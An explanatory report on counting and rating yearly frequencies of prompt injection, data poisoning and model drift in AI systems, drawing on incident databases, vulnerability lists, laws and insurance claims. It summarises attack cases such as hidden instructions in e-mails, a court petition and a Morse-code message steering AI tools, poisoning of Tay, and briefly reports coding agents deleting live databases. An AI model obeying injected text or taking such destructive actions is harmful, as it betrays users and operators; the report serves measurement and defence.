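# How often AI systems are attacked or fail: estimating yearly rates of prompt injection, data poisoning and model drift from incident reports

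## The three threats and what it means to count them per year

Quantitative risk analysis means estimating how often losses happen and how large they are. An organisation that applies it to its AI systems needs a yearly frequency for each thing that can go wrong with them. Three of those things are prompt injection and data poisoning, which are attacks, and model drift. Drift usually involves no attacker, because it happens when the world changes and a model that once worked well works less well.

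### What the threats are

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text as an instruction when it should only have processed it as data. A system built around a language model gives the model a single text that combines the designer's instructions with outside material, such as an e-mail or a web page. If an attacker has written instructions into that material, the model may carry them out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, separates direct injection, where the attacker is the user typing to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls something the model reads.

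Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, suffered an indirect injection after it began using an AI model on 21 December 2025 to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its public code page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, a security researcher warned the company of the weakness on 1 January 2026, but nobody acted until the researcher published the finding on 9 February. Cline then removed the feature within half an hour but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's program, which stayed available for about eight hours and installed an extra piece of software on users' computers. The extra software was harmless in itself, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

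Data poisoning means tampering with the data or components developers use to build a model, so that the model later misbehaves. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users' reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers who reported masses of spam as "not spam" to shift what the filter classifies as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four such large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report that any worked.

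Model drift is a change in a deployed model's performance caused by changes in the world, the model's inputs or the model itself. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a model built on years of low interest rates. At launch, the model predicts that 4 in 100 approved borrowers will default, and about 4 do. Interest rates then rise. Eighteen months later, the model still predicts 4 in 100, but 7 default. The lender is losing money, though nobody attacked the model and the failure didn't happen on any specific day. Security sources are a poor place to look for such cases. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude inaccuracy that arises without an adversary from their taxonomy.

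### Why they do not count alike

Prompt injection is the easiest of the three to count because each injection is a discrete act, but a single case can still have several dates. In the Cline case, the weakness appeared on 21 December, the injection took place no later than 9 February, and the harm came on 17 February. If the same sequence had started a few weeks earlier, the injection could have fallen in one calendar year and the harm in the next. Two analysts could then correctly put the case in different years, one counting by the date of the injection and the other by the date of the harm.

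The number of cases also depends on the rule for what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database records the whole Cline affair as a single incident, *Incident 1680*, with five reports, however many people installed the bad version. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. The database groups variants under the first reported case. This is sensible for a catalogue, but anyone estimating a frequency has to add the variants back in.

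Poisoning can take effect within hours or go unnoticed for years. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and users poisoned it so quickly that the company took it down less than 24 hours after its launch in 2016. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden change that stays inactive until a particular signal appears. Google's *Risks*, a guide to the security of AI systems, notes that a model with a backdoor functions normally until then. An attacker could plant one in March, a customer could start using the model in August, and somebody might discover the problem two years later or never. So a count of poisonings for any recent year is provisional. It may be zero because nobody has looked, and it can only rise as people discover more cases.

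Drift has no natural starting date. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and treats later investigations, lawsuits and fines as part of it. Under that rule the invented lender has had one incident, whether the bad predictions last six months or three years. But the lender has to set a threshold for when the episode began, such as 5 or 6 defaults in 100, before there is an event to count.

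### Five things that can be counted

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming e-mail, looks up customer files and drafts replies. All the figures in this example are made up.

When the assistant goes live in January, it sometimes follows instructions that it finds in incoming messages. This weakness is a *vulnerability*, whether or not anyone exploits it. In March a researcher with a separate copy of the same product sends it a crafted message and gets it to reveal a dummy file. That is a *demonstration*, a working attack on a real product with no victim. During the year outsiders send the firm 40 messages with hidden instructions. Each is an *attempt*, and the assistant ignores 38 of them. In June it follows one and attaches a customer's file to a draft, which an employee catches before it goes out. In September it follows another, and this time the reply goes out.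 Both cases are *incidents*, because the term includes harm that nearly happened. Only the September case is also a *loss*, because it costs the firm money in legal fees and calls to customers.

The firm's count of prompt injections for that year could be 40, 2 or 1, depending on what the count is for. A security team planning its filters cares about the 40 attempts, while an insurer cares about the single loss. The researcher's demonstration is the event the press is most likely to report, but it belongs in none of these counts because it happened on another copy of the product.

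Real collections differ in what they count as an incident. McGregor and colleagues define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and they list risks that have not yet led to harm as "issues" instead. For example, they don't count a news story about altered street signs that can fool an image-recognition program as an incident, because nobody had exploited the weakness. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a wider definition of an AI security incident that includes events in which a system's security is "potentially affected". They acknowledge that this includes vulnerabilities and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, and suggest that a stricter definition may be desirable later.

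The difference is large in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. One record resembles the invented assistant: in June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. The registry labels this case as demonstrated, since no source documents harm to a customer. A month later a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, which the registry labels as realised harm. Of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from researchers' reports to vendors, only 5 involved realised harm. Counting all 285 as incidents with victims would overstate the number by a factor of 57. Kumar and colleagues disclose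 a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that sells agent security, but on this point their labels make exaggerating the danger less likely. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also separates harm in the wild from demonstrations on shipped products.

The count also depends on how prompt injection is defined. Google treats jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions, as a type of prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues exclude text-only jailbreaks unless a concrete security or safety control failed. People attempt jailbreaks for amusement, so a prompt injection figure that includes them may be a poor measure of the risk to a company's e-mail.

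### From a count to a rate

A base rate is how often a defined event happens per unit of exposure, before one knows anything about the particular case. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. The basic formula is a division:

rate = number of events / exposure

A convenient unit of exposure is the system-year, one AI system in use for one year. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 200 firms each run one e-mail assistant for a full year and another 100 firms start theirs at the end of June. The exposure is 200 + (100 × 0.5) = 250 system-years. If the firms suffer 5 loss events in total, the base rate is 5 / 250 = 0.02 loss events per system-year, or one for every 50 system-years.

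Incident counts need to be compared with how much a system is used, because a popular system has more chances to fail. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, where the number of crashes can't be used to estimate risk without the distance driven. That distance is sometimes public, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes it from the records of California's motor vehicle department. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of how much e-mail assistants are used.

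Unreported events complicate the division. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three factors that a raw count mixes together: the tendency of people to notice and report incidents, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. Written as a product:

expected recorded events = rate × exposure × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that an event that happened ends up in the record. If a database shows 10 cases one year and 30 the next, the count alone cannot show whether the systems became three times as dangerous, three times as many were in use, or journalists reported three times as large a share of the incidents.

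The exposure for the four attempts on Gmail is one system over a few months. Because "early 2018" is not an exact date, we have to assume how long that period was. If it was a quarter of a year, the rate is 4 / 0.25 = 16 attempts per system-year. Hardly anyone else could use that figure, even though the arithmetic is correct. Few systems attract spammers as much as Gmail does, and Bursztein presents those months as an illustration of attacks, so they may well have been busier than usual.

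A yearly count is ambiguous if it leaves out the exposure. "Three a year" could describe the whole world, an industry, an organisation or a single system. The table shows what three events a year at each level would mean for a firm with 50 systems. The numbers of systems are made up, and the arithmetic assumes that all systems are equally at risk.

| "Three a year" across | Systems in use for the year | Rate per system-year | Events a year expected at a firm with 50 systems |
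|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.00015 |
| One industry | 20,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0075 |
| One organisation | 50 | 0.06 | 3 |
| One system | 1 | 3 | 150 |

The firm's expected number of events differs by a factor of a million between the top row and the bottom.

To estimate its own risk, an organisation needs what risk analysts call its loss event frequency, the expected number of loss-causing events per year. The term comes from FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used method. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines its vocabulary. With the base rate of 0.02 from above, a firm that runs 10 e-mail assistants would start from 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 loss events per year, or one every five years, and then adjust for how well protected it is compared with other firms. If an event can happen only once, The Open Group instead uses the probability that it happens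 within a stated period.

The same number can also be calculated from attempts, which FAIR calls threat events. FAIR multiplies the yearly number of threat events by the probability that one of them becomes a loss. For the invented firm in its first year, that is 40 × 1/40 = 1. FAIR's traditional name for this probability is "vulnerability", which in ordinary security language means a weakness. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* explains that "susceptibility" means the same thing as FAIR's "vulnerability", and using it avoids this confusion. FAIR can also cover drift, because The Open Group counts errors and failures as threats, alongside malicious people.

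### Who wants the numbers

FAIR Institute's *FAIR Model* (2025) defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. People use yearly rates to estimate that future loss, so a record of past events helps them only as far as next year resembles last year. According to The Open Group, a manager who faces a risk can accept it, pay for protection or pay someone else to cover the loss. In a hypothetical case where a firm expects 0.2 losses a year at $60,000 each, the average yearly cost is $12,000, and a filter priced at $30,000 a year is hard to justify unless a much larger loss is also possible. An insurer does the same multiplication as a first step towards setting a premium. Regulators can make organisations report incidents, and Bieringer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious ones. These reports give a regulator a count, but it needs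 a rate to tell whether a type of product has become more dangerous or has only sold well.

Estimating a yearly rate takes six steps. The analyst first defines the event, including when it begins and what counts as a repeat, and then records the cases that fit, from incident databases and any other available source. The third step is to correct the count for events that were never recorded or were recorded under the wrong label, and the fourth is to divide the result by exposure. A handful of cases is compatible with many underlying rates, so the fifth step is to estimate a range. The sixth is to test whether ranges made this way are calibrated, meaning that they contain the true value as often as the analyst says they will. Early mistakes carry through to the final estimate. For example, if the invented firm records its 40 attempts as 40 losses, its rate will be forty times too high even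 if it does the division correctly.

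## Which records of AI attacks and failures exist

No organisation keeps a register of prompt injections, data poisonings and model drift. Anyone counting them has to use records kept for other purposes, such as news archives, lists of software weaknesses, write-ups of attacks and reports to regulators. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a NIST workshop, gives a rough tally that adds up to more than 100 organisations that keep such records, but only about 7 of them collect AI or algorithmic incidents. The others cover related subjects such as data breaches, threat intelligence and product safety.

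### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review submissions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incident IDs. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' own summary of one event, and several reports can belong to it. McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026, when the highest incident ID was about 1470, so counting reports as incidents would have overstated the number about fourfold. By mid-November the database's front page showed an ID of 1828. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower than the highest ID, because editors retire an ID when they find a duplicate.

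The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 review, covered just over 750 incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists 101 new incident IDs (1153 to 1253) for August to October 2025. Atherton's next roundup (2026) lists 108, the roundup for February to April 2026 lists 109, and the one for May to July lists 148. Another 210 were added between the end of July and mid-November.

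An incident gets its ID when an editor creates the record, which can be years after the event, so the one-third rise in new IDs between the spring and summer of 2026 doesn't show that AI incidents became more frequent. Some of the incidents in the May to July batch are from 2020 and 2021. About 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through local news. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. The pace at which records are added also depends on how much time the editors have. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and reports that people annotate by hand.

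An analyst who wants a yearly count should sort incidents by the date of the event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in a longer episode. If neither is known, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the news story. Some incidents will therefore appear in a later year than the one they happened in.

A submission receives an ID only if it describes a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or near harm. By default, the guide excludes attack demonstrations that harmed nobody and drops in performance without meaningful consequences. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage, so an event is usually not an incident if a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

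These rules would exclude most of the events at the invented firm with the e-mail assistant, including the 38 attempts that the assistant ignored. The September reply that sent a customer's file to an outsider would qualify, but only if somebody made it public. Editors might disagree about the June draft, which an employee caught in time. Atherton and McGregor treat human operators as a possible part of an AI system, so one editor might see the employee as an outside intervention and another as a working safeguard within the system. The invented lender's drift could also qualify, since the guide counts financial loss as a harm, but again only if a public source described it.

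A single incident ID can cover very different amounts of harm. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is an autonomous bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Editors can record a coordinated campaign as a single incident, and the guide tells them not to create a separate record for every post, transaction or target. If an attacker sent the same malicious e-mail to 500 companies and 20 of their assistants followed its instructions, the database might well list one incident, while an insurer that covered all 20 companies would count 20 losses.

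An analyst has to read the database's records to find the three threats, because the four core fields list the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system, but not the type of attack. Two titles in the May to July batch clearly describe prompt injection. In Incident 1497, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court in order to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In Incident 1556, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer tokens worth $200,000. Incident 1510, in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over Instagram accounts, may be a third, depending on what the attackers wrote to the bot and how the analyst defines prompt injection.

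From February to July 2026 the database gained 257 IDs, and Atherton placed 23 of them in groups for AI agents, workflow failures and cybersecurity, where a prompt injection would most likely appear. Most of the 23 are not prompt injections. In several, coding agents deleted files or databases with no attacker involved, and in others, criminals used AI to attack ordinary computer systems.

Poisoning is even easier to overlook. Incident 6 is about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users poisoned in 2016. Its title describes the racist, sexist and anti-Semitic content the bot allegedly posted, so a search of the titles for "poisoning" would miss one of the best-known cases. Careful reading will not settle every case either, since some uncertainty about the cause and technical details of incidents is unavoidable, according to the 2024 review.

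Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to compare the safety of systems by their incident counts unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. Researchers can still search the database to show that a type of event has happened at least a certain number of times.

### Attempts to sort the database by threat

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is one of the few attempts to sort AI incidents into categories that a risk analyst could use. The three largest groups among the 133 incidents Huwyler classified were misuse (81 incidents, 61%), unreliable outputs (36, 27%) and supply chain attacks (7, 5%). That leaves 9 incidents for the other six categories combined: poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, drift and theft of intellectual property.

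The figures give only upper limits for drift and poisoning. Drift accounts for at most 9 of the 133 incidents, or 7%. The same limit applies to what Huwyler calls poisoning, but the supply chain category also includes compromised pre-trained models and poisoned software components. If all 7 supply chain incidents involved these, the limit for poisoning would rise to 16. Huwyler also lists one type of backdoor attack under misuse, so the maximum could be higher still.

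Huwyler's paper counts prompt injection under misuse, a category with seven sub-threats, including jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unapproved use of AI. The paper does not break down the 81 misuse cases, so the number of prompt injections could be anything from 0 to 81, though it is probably near the low end. In Atherton's groupings for February to July 2026, scams, political influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery make up 113 of the 257 incidents, compared with 23 in the groups for agents and cybersecurity. Those incidents entered the database later than Huwyler's, but deepfakes were already a large part of it in 2025.

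People can also disagree about which incidents count as attacks on AI systems. McGregor separates security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from misuse, in which someone uses the system to do harm. But McGregor counts misuse as a security incident if the user gets a model to comply with a request that the company hosting it meant it to refuse. Many of the cases that Huwyler calls misuse might therefore count as attacks in another tally.

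Huwyler's paper is inconsistent about which period its 133 incidents cover and which types were most common. The results section gives 30 May to 17 November 2025 and ranks misuse first, followed by unreliable outputs. The methods section gives 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, although the results describe the count for biases as low. The abstract dates the incidents to 2025, which supports the shorter period. Even for that period, the 133 may be only a selection, because the database added 101 IDs between August and October 2025 alone. Without a firm period and a clear selection rule, nobody can calculate a yearly rate from the 133.

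MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports. It labels about half of the incidents as intentional. The largest group involves malicious actors, and the vast majority of that group consists of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT's list of AI risks, which the tracker uses, has a single heading for security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems, so prompt injection and data poisoning would both fall under it. MIT reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers.

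Better classification would help with mislabelled cases, but it can't add incidents that nobody submitted, so the tracker is not a second source. The chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) also takes its data from the AI Incident Database. The same rise in all three would therefore be only one piece of evidence.

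### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection, though nobody submits reports to it yet. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (events in which AI led to actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.

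The OECD reported about 14,557 entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in late April 2026 and 17,629 in mid-September. By early December the monitor had 19,533, an average of about 23 new entries a day since April. Its methodology page gives two different rates, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

Many entries do not describe harm that has happened. Of the first 17 entries on the monitor's page in early December, 6 were hazards, including a forecast that AI could cause a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. An analyst can use the monitor's labels to remove hazards, but the labels are not always right. One entry labelled as an incident combined a real breach of Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Another entry with the same date appears to describe the same Canadian breach.

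More duplicates arise because the monitor adds articles to an event for no more than four days, and OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit or court ruling reported a year after an incident could therefore count as a new one, whereas editors of the AI Incident Database attach such stories to the original incident. The raw OECD total can be too high as well as too low, so an analyst has to remove the hazards and duplicates before using it even as a minimum.

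The entries list the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but they have no field for prompt injection, poisoning or drift. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even as the number of events rises, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

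The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is smaller and, like the AI Incident Database, compiled by people. Members of the public can suggest cases, and editors decide which to include. Because the repository also covers controversies, an entry may describe public criticism of a system that has not harmed anyone. A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations that actively gather AI incidents from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

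The totals from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor cannot simply be added together, because a prominent case could appear in all three. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out that the three databases use conflicting definitions of incidents and harms. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that they also record different amounts of detail, which makes it hard to match their entries.

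### Lists of vulnerabilities

Software security has a much older system of records, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known weakness in a product its own number. Several hundred authorised organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers, and the list has more than 300,000 entries. Each weakness has one entry regardless of how many attackers have exploited it, if any.

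CVE-2025-32711, for example, is a weakness that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It would still be one entry in the CVE list if criminals had used it against 300 companies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but it also has one entry per weakness, not per attack.

It is hard even to count the prompt injection weaknesses. Each CVE entry can name a type of weakness from a companion list, which has included a type for unsafe input to language models since 2024. But the organisation that files the entry chooses the type and the wording. Microsoft described the Copilot weakness as "AI command injection", so a search for "prompt injection" in the descriptions would not find it.

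GitHub, a platform for sharing code, publishes advisories about weaknesses in open-source software. A program's maintainers can submit advisories, and GitHub's staff review the ones for the most common programming languages. Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), a project that Google started, combines GitHub's advisories with many other lists in a common format. The same weakness can have a CVE number, a GitHub number and an OSV record, so an analyst should match these records before counting weaknesses.

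GitHub and OSV also list malicious packages, which attackers publish to harm whoever installs them. These entries record real attacks and are the closest thing in the vulnerability lists to a count of poisonings. But most of the packages have nothing to do with AI. For the rest, an analyst would have to check whether each package tampered with a model or its data, or only stole passwords from a developer who worked on AI. The entries usually don't show how many organisations installed the package.

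The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a smaller, specialised list that accepts reports about weaknesses in AI systems. Unlike the general lists, it has categories for drift. But a drift entry shows that a model's performance can deteriorate under certain conditions, not how many organisations were affected.

Vulnerability lists can help an analyst estimate what FAIR calls susceptibility, but not the number of attempts. The number of new entries may also rise only because more researchers are looking for weaknesses.

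### Attack case studies and confidential sharing

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It includes several dozen case studies, which outsiders can propose and MITRE's staff edit. Each one traces an attack step by step. MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, so readers can leave out demonstrations. It lists the chatbot Tay as an incident. In PoisonGPT, which it lists as an exercise, researchers altered a language model to give a false answer and uploaded it to a public model library.

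MITRE collects case studies in its ATLAS catalogue to illustrate techniques, so it has little reason to add more examples of an attack the catalogue already explains. The number of case studies is therefore a poor guide to how common each attack is. Drift is missing because, as Huwyler notes, ATLAS focuses on malicious attacks and largely excludes failures without an attacker.

In October 2024, MITRE and a group of companies launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents in confidence. Any organisation can submit a report, and participants receive anonymised information about other incidents. This could eventually produce better data than news reports, since the victims describe what happened. For now, an analyst outside the scheme can't see how many incidents it has received. To estimate a yearly rate, even a participant would need to know how many organisations would have reported an incident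 if they had suffered one.

In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. The Forum does not publish the individual reports. Its members build models, so the reports leave out companies that only use AI, which suffer many of the losses.

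Drift has no comparable scheme. McGregor suggests this is because companies have a shared interest in exchanging information about attackers, whereas recording their own products' failures could expose them to liability.

### Reports that laws require

A legal duty to report could make incident records less dependent on news coverage and voluntary reporting. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory repository under US federal oversight. Officials could investigate its validated reports, and people could also report anonymously. Existing laws and those soon to take effect are much narrower.

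**Article 73 of the EU's AI Act** requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to decide on credit, jobs or access to public services, to report any serious incident to a national authority. The law defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies generally must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and the most widespread or disruptive cases. The Act does not require authorities to publish the individual reports.

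Article 73 will not produce many reports for some time, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Even then, the article would cover little of the three threats, as the two invented companies illustrate. An assistant that drafts replies to e-mail is not normally a high-risk system, so the rules would not cover prompt injections against it. The lender's model would be high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness. But if drift merely causes the lender to approve too many bad loans, nobody's fundamental rights have suffered and the lender probably has nothing to report. If the model began to reject applicants unlawfully because of their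 ethnic origin, the lender might have to report a serious incident. The authority would then receive a report about discrimination that might not mention drift.

**Article 55 of the AI Act** covers providers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2025 they have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These reports are not public either. The same definition of a serious incident applies, so a provider would not normally have to report a prompt injection that exposed one customer's file.

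**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Poisoning a model could qualify if people were hurt as a result, but everyday prompt injection and drift would not. The public can also submit reports. Individual reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals.

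**New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They will have to publish their safety frameworks, but they won't have to publish their incident reports.

**Illinois's SB 315**, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028. An audit may reveal whether a developer has a sound process for recording incidents, which would help an analyst judge how complete its reports are.

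At the federal level, H.R. 9333 is only a bill, so nobody has to report anything under it.

Older laws may require companies to report more prompt injections than the new ones do. If the invented firm were in the EU, it would probably have to tell the data protection authority about the customer's file within 72 hours, because the file contained personal data. The same duty would apply if an employee had sent the file by mistake. A regulator could therefore start counting prompt injections from its existing breach reports, but it would first have to ask companies whether an AI system was involved.

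### Insurance claims

Insurers are better placed than anyone else to calculate a yearly rate. A claim usually has a date and an amount, and insurers know how many policies they had in force, a measure of exposure that the public databases lack. However, no public set of claims appears to separate prompt injection, data poisoning and model drift.

Insurers' reports on cyber claims tend to use categories such as ransomware and payment fraud. If a prompt injection caused an assistant to pay a false invoice, the insurer might record the loss as payment fraud. Model drift would rarely lead to a cyber claim, because no one has broken into anything. Claims on specialised AI policies would be more relevant. The reinsurer Munich Re, for instance, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but it does not appear to publish how often customers claim.

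An insurer could fill part of this gap for its own customers by asking on its claims form what role AI played in the loss. The answers would still leave out losses that the policy excludes and losses smaller than the deductible, which is the part of a loss that the customer pays.

### What each source can supply

The table rates each source by whether it can supply a count of actual events. "Lower bound only" means an analyst can look for real cases by reading the entries, but can't tell from the source how many are missing. No source has a usable count of any of the three threats.

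| Source | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Model drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Lower bound only | Lower bound only | Lower bound only |
| OECD monitor, without hazards and duplicates | Lower bound only | Lower bound only | Lower bound only |
| AIAAIC, without controversies that caused no harm | Lower bound only | Lower bound only | Lower bound only |
| MIT tracker | Nothing beyond the AI Incident Database | Nothing beyond the AI Incident Database | Nothing beyond the AI Incident Database |
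| CVE and AVID | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| GitHub advisories and OSV | Nothing | Lower bound only, from malicious packages | Nothing |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies, without exercises | Lower bound only | Lower bound only | Nothing |
| MITRE's sharing scheme and the Frontier Model Forum | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
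| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing so far | Nothing so far | Nothing |
| Insurance claims | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |

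## What distorts a count: unreported events, late reports and wrong labels

Suppose a prompt injection makes a company's AI assistant send a customer's file to a stranger. Before the leak appears in an incident database, someone has to notice it and trace it to the assistant instead of blaming a careless employee. The company, the customer or another person who knows about it has to disclose it. A journalist or a member of the public then has to report it to the database, and the editors have to accept it as an incident.

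The reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing these five steps:

expected recorded events = true events × noticed × traced × disclosed × picked up × admitted

Each factor is the share of events that pass a step, out of those that passed the step before.

### How a rise in disclosure looks like a rise in attacks

The table follows 1,000 prompt injection losses in each of two years through the five steps. All the numbers are made up. In the second year, companies disclose 30% of the cases they have traced instead of 10%, perhaps because of a new law.

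| Step | Share that passes, year 1 | Losses left, year 1 | Share that passes, year 2 | Losses left, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 50% | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| Traced to the AI system | 60% | 300 | 60% | 300 |
| Disclosed | 10% | 30 | 30% | 90 |
| Picked up | 50% | 15 | 50% | 45 |
| Admitted | 80% | 12 | 80% | 36 |

The database lists 12 losses in the first year and 36 in the second, so an analyst who saw only the database would think that successful attacks had tripled. The analyst could just as easily miss a real increase. If the true number of losses doubled to 2,000 while disclosure fell to 5%, the database would again list 12.

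An analyst who knew the reporting probability, here 0.012, could divide the 12 records by it to recover the 1,000 losses. In practice the five shares are guesses, and their errors multiply. If the shares for noticing, tracing and disclosing could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the actual number of losses could be anywhere from about 300 to 3,400.

The probability that a loss is reported also depends on its size. If 10 of the 1,000 losses are large, and 70% of those reach the database but only 0.5% of the other 990 do, the database will hold 7 large losses and about 5 small ones. An insurer who took these 12 as typical would conclude that most losses from prompt injection are large, when only 1 in 100 is.

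Each of the three threats tends to go uncounted at a different step. Prompt injections are easy to miss when tracing an incident to its cause, because a file sent to the wrong person looks the same whether a model or an employee sent it. Most poisonings probably go unnoticed, because a poisoned model may behave normally for years. Drift can be noticed but go unpublished. A lender, for example, can detect it only by comparing predictions with what borrowers later did, and has little reason to publish the result.

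Vendors have recently changed their rules for receiving reports of weaknesses, which could affect the vulnerability lists in the way the table shows. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for outsiders to report a weakness, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it. The figure was 6 of 7 for data poisoning and 3 of 11 for jailbreaks.

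Piao and colleagues found that seven companies changed their rules on AI weaknesses in 2023, at least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025. Many of these companies began accepting reports about AI products for the first time, which could account for some of any rise in published AI weaknesses over those years. The size of this effect is unknown because the study examined policies, not the number of reports.

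### Why companies avoid recording harm

A company faces different pressures when it suffers or causes a loss than when it receives a tip about a weakness. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that liability law discourages companies from recording the harm their AI systems do. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies to contribute their own records to a shared system, but eight years later this has mostly not happened.

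The argument is that the companies that understand their failures best have the strongest reason not to write them down. Anyone suing for damages must show that harm occurred, and an honest internal incident record describes the harm and often its cause. In a lawsuit, the company may have to hand over that record during legal discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. McGregor thinks the pressure not to keep such records is growing, because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending the outcome.

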